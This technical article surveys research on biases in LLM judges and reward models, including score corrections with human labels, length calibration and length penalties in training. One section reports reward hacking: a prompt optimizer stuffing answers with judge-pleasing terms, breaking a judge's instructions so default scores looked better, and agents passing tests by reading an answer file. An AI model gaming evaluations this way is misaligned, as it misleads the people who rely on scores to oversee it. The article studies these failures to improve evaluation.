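Warning a judge is one of many ways to change how it reaches its verdicts, rather than adjusting its scores afterwards. Soumik tested five judges with nine such strategies, including a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, swapping the order of the answers and pooling several verdicts. The strongest strategy on ordinary questions combined a rubric, reasoning and swapping.

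In the table, a preference of 1 means the judge always chose the Markdown version, or the longer one, and −1 means it never did. Both preferences come from the content-matched pairs described earlier. Agreement is between the judge and human labels on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Markdown preference, basic prompt | Length preference, basic → combined | Human agreement, basic → combined |
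|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 → 0.32 | 66.0% → 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 → 0.36 | 63.5% → 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 → 0.14 | 58.0% → 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 65.0% → 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 → 0.28 | 65.0% → 65.7% |

The gains for Claude and Gemini Flash are too large to be chance, so debiasing strategies can bring a judge closer to human ratings. But on LLMBar, a set of questions where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks attractive, the combined strategy lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. This is partly because the strategy declares a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of the answers. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

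The gains in agreement on MT-Bench did not come from removing the two biases in the table. Four of the five judges favoured length more under the combined strategy than before, and Claude's Markdown preference rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompt helps by making the judge's verdicts more consistent when the answers swap places. If human raters also favour longer answers, that could explain some of the higher agreement. A developer who looked only at agreement would conclude that the debiasing had worked and miss the stronger preference for length.

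The table also shows why a length coefficient fitted to one judge can be wrong for another. Ignoring ties, Llama's preference of 0.44 means that it chose the longer version 72% of the time, or log-odds of 0.94. Claude's preference of −0.12 means that it chose the longer version 44% of the time, or log-odds of −0.24. Subtracting Llama's 0.94 from Claude's log-odds would give −1.18, a 23% chance of choosing the longer version. A correction that makes Llama neutral would turn Claude's slight preference for the shorter version into a strong one.

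Refitting the regression for each judge avoids this mistake, but the coefficient also depends on the judge's instructions. GPT-4o was nearly neutral about length with the basic prompt but clearly favoured longer answers with the combined one. Anyone who revises a judging prompt therefore has to refit the style coefficients.

The judges' preference for Markdown also varied with the type of question. Claude preferred Markdown in every mathematics pair but had no net preference in creative writing, while GPT-4o's net preference for Markdown was 0.35 in mathematics and −0.45 in creative writing. Each figure rests on only ten questions, judged in both orders. If the difference is real, a single Markdown coefficient for all the prompts in Arena-Hard-Auto's second version would deduct too little from formatted answers to technical questions and too much from formatted stories.

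## Correcting judge scores with a sample of human labels

A sample of human labels can correct a judge's score without anyone specifying which features bias the judge, as style control requires. People grade a random sample of a model's answers, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its average score on all the answers. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this into a general method for any machine-learning system whose predictions are easy to get but sometimes wrong.

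Suppose a judge passes 70% of a model's 10,000 answers as acceptable. People then label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source. The judge passes 72% of these and the people pass 60%, so the judge is 12 points too generous. The corrected pass rate is

$$0.70-(0.72-0.60)=0.58.$$

The same sum can be written as 0.60 + (0.70 − 0.72). This starts from the human result and uses the judge only to lower it by 0.02, because the judge's verdicts suggest that the labelled answers were slightly better than the rest.

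### How much uncertainty the labels leave

The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the people disagree in each direction. Suppose the 200 answers divide like this:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 110 | 34 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 46 |

The judge's error is +1 for 34 answers, −1 for 10 and 0 for the other 156. Its mean is 0.12 and its variance is 0.22 − 0.12², or 0.206. With $n$ labelled answers and $N$ answers that only the judge has graded, the variance of the corrected rate is

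$$\frac{0.206}{n}+\frac{0.70\times0.30}{N}=0.00103+0.00002=0.00105.$$

The standard error is 3.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% ± 6.3 points. About 98% of the variance comes from the 200 labels, so having the judge grade a million answers would barely narrow the interval. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many labels.

The labels alone would have given 60% ± 6.8, so adding the 10,000 judge verdicts improved the precision about as much as 29 extra labels would have. With a less accurate judge, the corrected interval can be wider than the one from labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's adjustment a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the variance. In the example the best weight is 0.57, and the estimate becomes 58.9% ± 5.8, about as precise as an estimate from 279 labels alone.

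### What the subtraction cancels

The 12 points include all of the judge's errors, whether too generous or too strict, and whatever their cause. Some of the 34 wrongly passed answers may have been padded, some may have cited invented studies, and some may have contained an error that the judge missed. Regression on length could have corrected only for the padding. Subtracting the average error also doesn't penalize answers that are better because they are longer, since people pass those answers too and the judge's approval therefore doesn't count as an error.

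However, the method corrects only the average. It doesn't identify the 34 wrongly passed answers or change any individual verdict. A developer who uses those verdicts to select answers or train a model still rewards whatever the judge passes. The human labels can reveal the exploitation afterwards, provided they are for the new model's answers.

### Old labels and a new model

Suppose the developer now trains the model against this judge. The answers become more confident but no better, and the judge's pass rate rises from 70% to 80%. Subtracting the old 12-point correction gives 68%, an apparent gain of 10 points. Fresh human labels would show that the true rate is still 58% and that the judge now overestimates it by 22 points. The old correction is wrong because training has changed the judge's average error.

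One response is to check an old correction on a few labelled answers from each new model. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fitted a correction to one model's answers and tested it on four others, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. It held for three of them but overrated a deliberately unhelpful model by 0.31 on average, which the check detected. (GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the study tests agreement with a stronger model rather than with people.)

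A small sample of labels can easily miss a smaller change in the judge's error. In the example, the judge's average error on 50 labelled answers has a standard error of about 6 points, so the check would miss a 10-point change about two times in three. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examined 448 cases in which a judge's calibration was carried over from one type of task to another. Calibration here means the match between the judge's stated probabilities and how often it is right. The paper's test for rejecting an old calibration was too weak at the available sample sizes, and sixteen labels from the new task were more useful for recalibrating the judge than for running that test.

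Another problem arises when an evaluator keeps adding labels until the result looks decisive, because that result will too often be due to chance. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated checks after every task, up to 3,000 tasks. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs, compared with 99.5% for wider intervals designed for continuous monitoring. The guarantee for the wider intervals requires the model to stay the same throughout, so it doesn't apply to a model in training.

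### Labels borrowed from another model

Reusing one model's labels to correct another model's score saves money, but simply subtracting the first model's error does not work. This is true even if the judge passes good and bad answers at the same rates for every model. In the example, the judge passes 91.7% of good answers and 42.5% of bad ones. If 80% of a second model's answers are good, the judge will pass 81.8% of all its answers, an error of 1.8 points. Subtracting the first model's error of 12 points would make the second model look 10 points worse than it is.

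Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this problem with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of bad answers it fails. If the judge passes a share $p$ of all answers, the corrected rate is

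$$\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}=\frac{0.818+0.575-1}{0.917+0.575-1}=0.80.$$

This lets evaluators reuse labels as long as $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the same for every model. Surface biases violate that condition. For example, a judge biased toward a confident tone will pass more of the wrong answers from a model that always sounds confident.

The error can be large enough to reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points. "Shared labels" means the formula above with one set of error rates for both models, and "own labels" means the weighted correction from *PPI++* with separate labels for each model.

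| Subject and judge | True lead | Judge alone | Shared labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared labels gave a worse result than no correction in all four cases. In biology, Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. The formula's denominator was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. Separate labels put the better model ahead in biology but overstated its lead by 9 to 10 points, so they don't fully correct for a very poor judge.

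Ameur and colleagues found a similar problem with agents, which work through a task in many steps. In their partly simulated comparison of four agents, reusing error rates made the estimate of one agent's success rate wrong by 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 runs. A fresh random sample of labels for each agent kept the average error below 0.3 points. One reason may be that judges do worse on long tasks. In an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite, three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of agent runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third.

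### When the labellers share the bias

The method treats human labels as the truth. Suppose only 50% of the example model's answers are good, but people pass 60% because a confident tone sways them too. The correction then lowers the score to about 58%, which is still about 8 points too high. More labels from the same people would make the estimate more precise without removing their bias. Chatbot Arena's voters favour long answers, so labels from similar voters would carry that preference into the corrected score.

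Biased labels also make it hard to tell whether another correction works. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted judges' rankings for length and compared them with reference labels. The adjustment helped on LLMBar, where the human labels don't reward superficial appeal. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked the answers and favoured detail, the share of the top two answers that the judges recovered fell from 58% to 52%. The adjustment also hurt on a set of human-graded summaries. Longer summaries got higher grades there, and the grades can't show whether those summaries were better or the graders liked length.

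Experts who check facts against sources should be less swayed by tone than casual voters, but their labels cost more, so it matters how much a judge can reduce the number of labels needed.

### Why a judge can at best halve the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right, and the judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the labels. The result requires the judge's accuracy to be at least 50%.

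The argument has two steps. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Even an unlimited number of verdicts can only account for a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in the labels, and the rest has to be averaged out by collecting labels. Each label is then worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no correction of this type can do better than the weighted one. In the worked example $\rho^2$ is 0.29, so the factor is 1.4.

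The second step is to show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model. Take a model that gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and a judge that is also right 95% of the time, so each makes 50 errors. At best, the judge flags all 50 wrong answers and another 50 that are right, so a flagged answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. This gives a $\rho^2$ of 0.47 and a factor of 1.9. At worst, the judge passes every answer. It still agrees with the labels 95% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information and save no labels. To prove the general case, Dorner and colleagues write $\rho^2$ in terms of the two accuracies and the judge's specificity and check every possible maximum. The largest value approaches one half as both accuracies approach 100%.

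Measured savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but a similar limit applies.

The limit matters most for a new model that outperforms every available judge. It is looser where checking an answer is easier than producing one. If the judge makes a fifth as many errors as the model, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 10. The proof assumes the labelled answers are a simple random sample. Choosing them separately within each subject could raise the factor, but on MMLU it rarely rose above 2 within a subject.

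### Reporting a corrected score

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the judged answers and the human labels. They tested it on Chatbot Arena votes with GPT-4.1 mini as judge, using 10% of the comparisons as the labelled sample. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to tell apart models of similar strength.

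Their formula is more precise than using the same labels without a judge only if the judge is accurate enough. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the model being judged is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1 mini met it.

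Fiedler recommends that reports state which correction they use, how many labels it uses, whether models share those labels, and which sources of random variation the interval covers. They should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, since a clear difference is a warning against sharing labels. Passing this check isn't enough, however. In the mathematics comparison, the judges' error rates did not differ clearly between the two models, yet shared labels produced a confident but false lead for Qwen.

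### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, March 2026) proposed a method that needs no human labels. The method measures how much a judge's scores change when an answer changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as its formatting. It then shrinks all scores towards a central value and adds random noise.

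Despite the title, the guarantee concerns the stability of the scores. Let $D$ be a fixed batch of answers, $D'$ the same batch after a random irrelevant change to one answer, and $M$ the list of scores after shrinking and noise. The method guarantees that

$$\Pr\big[\lVert M(D)-M(D')\rVert>\tau\big]\le\delta,$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the summed squared changes. With the settings $\tau=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, there is at most a 1% chance that the whole list moves by more than 0.5.

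This holds only under several conditions:

- The judge and the batch of answers stay fixed, so the guarantee doesn't extend to answers that a model writes after further training.
- The random changes must represent the biases of concern. An unmeasured bias is covered only if its typical effect is no larger than the measured one.
- The evaluator must know the typical effect, measured as a root mean square. In practice it is estimated from a limited number of changes, and an underestimate can break the guarantee.
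- That effect must be smaller than $\tau\sqrt{\delta/2}$, or about 0.035 at these settings. Shrinking the scores makes this possible for judges that react more strongly.

The last condition exposes a weakness, because shrinking the scores reduces real differences between answers along with the bias. Suppose two answers score 6 and 7, and reformatting the weaker one raises it to 8. Shrinking all scores tenfold towards 5 turns 6, 7 and 8 into 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. The bias now adds only 0.2 to the weaker answer's score, but that answer still overtakes the better one. The noise does not reliably prevent this, because the theorem sets only an upper limit on it, so it can be close to zero.

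Feuer and colleagues say they make no claim about the accuracy of the scores. They tested the method on Arena-Hard-Auto with four judges, including GPT-4o mini and QwQ-32B, and the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. Those rankings already contained the judges' biases, so a high correlation may mean that the adjusted scores still contain them.

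## Reward models: length calibration tested by selecting the best of many answers

A sample of human labels corrects a model's average score but not its individual verdicts. Two published corrections for reward models instead change each answer's score, so a developer can use the corrected scores to choose between answers. This is a harder test because the highest scores tend to belong to answers that the reward model overrates, so an error too rare to move an average can still determine which answer is chosen.

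### Why selection is a harder test

Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N answers without changing the language model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the risk of choosing an overrated answer to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. If 64 answers are equally good and the reward errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by about 2.3 on average. The same kind of luck can inflate the best score among model variants tested privately on Chatbot Arena.

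*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection also concentrates on a small part of the score range. The selected answer is among the 1% of possible answers to a prompt that the reward model scores highest whenever at least one of the N draws is. The probability of this is $1-0.99^N$, which is 4% for N = 4 and 47% for N = 64. A reward model whose scores are wrong only in the top 1% would therefore do well on an accuracy benchmark but could spoil almost half of best-of-64 selections.

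In the theory of Gui and colleagues, the effect of selecting from more answers depends on how common very large scoring errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent of quality, the selected answers keep improving as the number of answers, N, grows. If extreme errors are much more common than that, the selected answers eventually become no better than random ones. On real answers with known correctness, Gui and colleagues found few cases where quality fell as N grew, all in code generation.

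Best-of-N also depends only on how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change which answer is selected, and this matters for length correction.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward $r$ is the sum of an answer's quality $r^*$ and a bonus $b$ that depends only on its length:

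$$r(x)=r^*(x)+b(|x|)$$

The method estimates the bonus for length from the average reward of answers of similar length, using a local regression called LOESS. For example, to find the expected reward at 1,500 characters, it takes the one-third of answers closest to that length, gives the nearer ones more weight, fits a straight line to their rewards and uses the line's value at 1,500. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Doing this at every length produces a curve, and the corrected reward is the original reward minus the curve's value at the answer's length.

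Suppose the curve is at 1.0 for 1,000 characters and 1.5 for 2,000. Subtracting it lowers the reward of a 2,000-character answer from 2.0 to 0.5 and that of a 1,000-character answer from 1.7 to 0.7, so the shorter answer now ranks first. The method needs no human labels, and correcting 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor.

On RewardBench, the correction raised the scores of 33 reward models by 2.9 points on average, or 3.1 when Huang and colleagues first applied a fixed length penalty. These gains are hard to interpret because the better answer in RewardBench is often the shorter one. Always choosing the shorter answer gives 60% accuracy overall and 90% on the Chat Hard subset. The average gain was largest when they subtracted 1.4 times the curve, so overcorrecting for length raises RewardBench scores further.

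Huang and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence. Two reward models scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a training pair for DPO. In all four combinations of language model and reward model, correcting the rewards raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points and made answers 15% to 24% shorter. DPO lowered average results on eight standard benchmarks, but by less when the rewards were corrected. The researchers did not measure whether the answers also became more confident or agreeable.

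### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) correct the reward model internally in *One Bias After Another*. A reward model first represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the vector $h$. Its final layer then usually computes the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers.

Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school mathematics problems in a concise and a verbose version. They averaged the vectors for each version and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, rescaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that separates verbose from concise answers, known as a linear probe. The correction removes whatever part of $h$ lies along that direction:

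$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

In a toy case, each answer is represented by two numbers, the second of which measures verbosity. A concise answer is (2, 1) and its verbose version is (2, 3). With weights of 1 and 0.5, their rewards are 2.5 and 3.5. The correction sets the second number to 0, so both vectors become (2, 0) and both rewards become 2. Because the concise and verbose versions answer the same questions, differences between questions cancel out of the probe.

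The study covered five reward models. An older one based on DeBERTa favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one, probably because their developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length. The probe reduced the bias in both directions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, which Fein and colleagues count as no significant loss under a test that tolerates a drop of five points.

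The same technique worked less well on other biases. For confidence, the measure was the correlation between the confidence level a reward model prefers and whether the answer is right. Removing the confidence direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing only half of the direction left the second model at 0.35, so the full correction was too strong for that model.

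For sycophancy, the probe overcorrected and removed useful information, since agreeing with the user was sometimes right. On one set of questions, it cut how often a Skywork model accepted a user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut how often the model accepted a user's right answer, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

### Both corrections under best-of-64

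Lamparth and colleagues tested both length corrections by having each of the five reward models choose one of 64 answers to each prompt, before and after correction. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, wrote the answers. The researchers fitted the corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on 512 other AlpacaEval instructions and 807 other problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Lamparth and Fein helped develop the probe, so they were comparing their own method with a competitor's, which they ran with its default settings.

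The LOESS calibration succeeded by the usual check. Across the pooled AlpacaEval answers to all prompts, the mean absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The next table instead gives the correlation within prompts, calculated separately for each prompt's 64 answers and then averaged. The win rate is length-controlled and compares the selected answers with those the uncorrected reward model selects, so 50% means no change.

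| AlpacaEval | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, LOESS | Correlation, probe | Win rate, LOESS | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

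After LOESS calibration, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers to the same prompt. In three of them, the correlation between score and length was further from zero than before. Two models selected significantly worse answers, two selected slightly but significantly better ones, and one showed no clear change. The probe moved all five correlations towards zero and improved the win rate for four of the five models.

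GSM8K has an answer key, so accuracy there doesn't depend on a judge.

| GSM8K | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, LOESS | Correlation, probe | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, LOESS | Accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
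| Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Here, all five correlations were positive after LOESS calibration. The four newer models had shown almost no length bias, and the correction introduced a bias toward longer answers. Mean accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2% with LOESS and rose to 62.8% with the probe, though almost all of the probe's gain came from DeBERTa.

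### Why the pooled correlation misled

A correction that removes the pooled correlation between length and reward can create a length bias within prompts. Suppose length doesn't affect a reward model's scores among answers to the same prompt, but the model gives higher rewards to all answers to prompt B, which also happen to be longer.

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Original reward | Deduction | Corrected reward |
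|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A | 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 300 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 400 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

A straight line fitted to the four original rewards rises by 0.01 per token, so the correction deducts 0.01 for each token. The pooled correlation between length and corrected reward is then exactly zero. But the two answers to each prompt were tied before the correction, and now the shorter one scores one point higher, so selection always picks it.

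The prompt is a confounder here because it affects both the length of the answers and their rewards, and the regression attributes the whole difference between prompts to length. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that length is unrelated to which of two answers to the same prompt is better. But they fit the curve to individual answers from all prompts, so the method also requires a prompt's average reward to be unrelated to the length of its answers.

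This probably explains why the bias went in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the pooled correlation was about three times the average correlation within prompts, so the fitted curve was too steep for comparing answers to the same prompt. On GSM8K, harder problems may lead to longer answers and lower rewards. The curve would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would give longer answers extra points.

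One remedy is to subtract each prompt's average reward and average length before fitting. In the example, the original rewards don't vary within a prompt, so the slope would be zero and the correction would deduct nothing for length.

The pooled correlation can also mislead in the other direction. On RewardBench 2, the probe raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues interpret this increase as partly undoing the model's bias against long answers, but a developer who wanted zero correlation would count it as a failure.

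### Which failures are overcorrection?

The clearest harm from LOESS calibration was to the AllenAI model on GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 3.6 points, or about 29 of the 807 problems. The model also began to favour longer answers, so the correction introduced a length bias of its own. That bias may explain the lost accuracy, but the selected answers could also have changed in other ways.

On AlpacaEval, the calibration turned the three Skywork models' preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones. This overshoot counts as overcorrection here only if answer quality also falls. The win rate fell significantly for just one model, Skywork Qwen 8B. Skywork Qwen 0.6B overshot the most but still selected slightly better answers.

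The win rate fell for two models, AllenAI and Skywork Qwen 8B. This may be overcorrection, with the calibration discarding useful long answers, or bias substitution, with selection shifting towards answers with a more confident or agreeable tone. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure these features and leave both explanations open. They also note that the length-controlled win rate still responds somewhat to length. The losses are small, at 1.3 and 1.8 points below 50%.

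The probe's four wins on AlpacaEval may likewise reflect either better answers or answers with more of some other feature that the judge likes. Three of those four reward models changed by at most 0.2 points on GSM8K. The fourth, DeBERTa, gained 3.6 points and had by far the strongest length bias within prompts. Its gain is the best evidence in the experiment that removing a length bias actually improved the selected answers.

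The AllenAI model shows the risk of relying on the within-prompt correlation alone. The probe brought the correlation almost to zero on AlpacaEval, yet the win rate fell to 46.2%, the worst result for either method. The model's slight preference for shorter answers may have been useful, or the probe may have removed other information along with it. Researchers could test these explanations with little effort by measuring tone, formatting and expressed confidence in the 64 answers and comparing what each version of the reward model selects.

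### An optimizer that can rewrite the prompt

Best-of-N can only choose among answers that a fixed model writes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which an optimizer, itself a language model, rewrites an agent's prompt and keeps the changes that raise the agent's score. Most of the agents reviewed legal and commercial documents. In one test, an LLM judge checked whether an agent's reasons for flagging a contract clause matched those of a human reviewer.

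After finding that the judge favoured certain technical terms, the optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard preamble full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. A length correction would at most have offset the extra words in the preamble, because it does not adjust for vocabulary.

In another case, the optimizer was revising the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing readable ratings. The surrounding software recorded a 3 for every missing rating. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system therefore adopted the broken instructions, a failure that no adjustment for surface features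 would have caught.

One engineer made these observations on test sets of 9 to 100 cases and did not compare corrected judges with uncorrected ones. The observations show that an optimizer can find such weaknesses, but not how often it will.

Wahi recommends fixed mechanical checks that can overrule the judge, along with test cases that no honest agent can pass. The second idea came from a faulty case in a set of 47, which required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. Some agents passed all 47 cases, including that one, because they had found a file with the expected answers. Without access to files, the same agent setup scored 68.1%.

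## A length penalty in reinforcement learning and its side effects

Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning changes the policy. A reward model scores the policy's answers, and an algorithm then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After hundreds of steps, the policy may write answers it would almost never have produced at the start. To limit this drift, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Much early work used the PPO algorithm. A newer one, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

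The simplest length correction in this setting deducts something from the reward for every token.

### How much of the early gains was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data. To measure how much the reward rose among answers of similar length, they grouped the answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin.

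| Preference data | Mean tokens, before → after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers had similar lengths before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the figure was 15%.

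The win rates are against the starting model, with LLM judges simulating human raters. The last column shows the results of replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, which worked about as well. The judges' preference for longer answers only partly explains this. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a win rate of only 48%, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained policy. Training on length alone must have also changed something else in the answers that the judges favored.

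Singhal and colleagues also tried a length penalty. In two of the three settings, the reward did not rise during training. On RLCD, the penalty cut answers from 94 to 72 tokens, and the resulting policy won 44% of comparisons with the unpenalized one. Balancing the preference data, so that the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer, had mixed results. It clearly succeeded only on Stack Exchange, where the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons against ordinary PPO's.

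ODIN, a method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and uses only the quality output to guide training. The method relies on separating the two cleanly. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two-output models and length-balanced data both weakened the link between reward and length. Both also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer, which looks like overcorrection.

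### A penalized training run

None of this earlier work shows what a penalized policy does instead of writing long answers. Lamparth and colleagues ran a GRPO experiment to find out. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward $R$ came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five reward models in their best-of-64 test. They changed the reward to

$$R-\lambda\cdot\frac{\text{tokens}}{100},$$

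where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda=8$, an answer that is 100 tokens longer than another needs 8 more points from the reward model to break even. The researchers used $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. Each of the twelve runs took 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, with four answers per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

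The researchers measured length on 50 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. For accuracy and confidence, they used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia quiz without answer options. The model gave an answer and estimated the probability that it was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answer with the key. For MMLU, the model only had to give the letter of the right option. To test for sycophancy, they had a simulated user question the model's answers and counted how often the model abandoned a correct one.

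The AUROC in the table measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
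| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

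At $\lambda=8$ the policy wrote shorter answers, as intended, but it was also wrong more often, slightly more confident, and worse at signalling which answers to trust. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy showed no reliable change.

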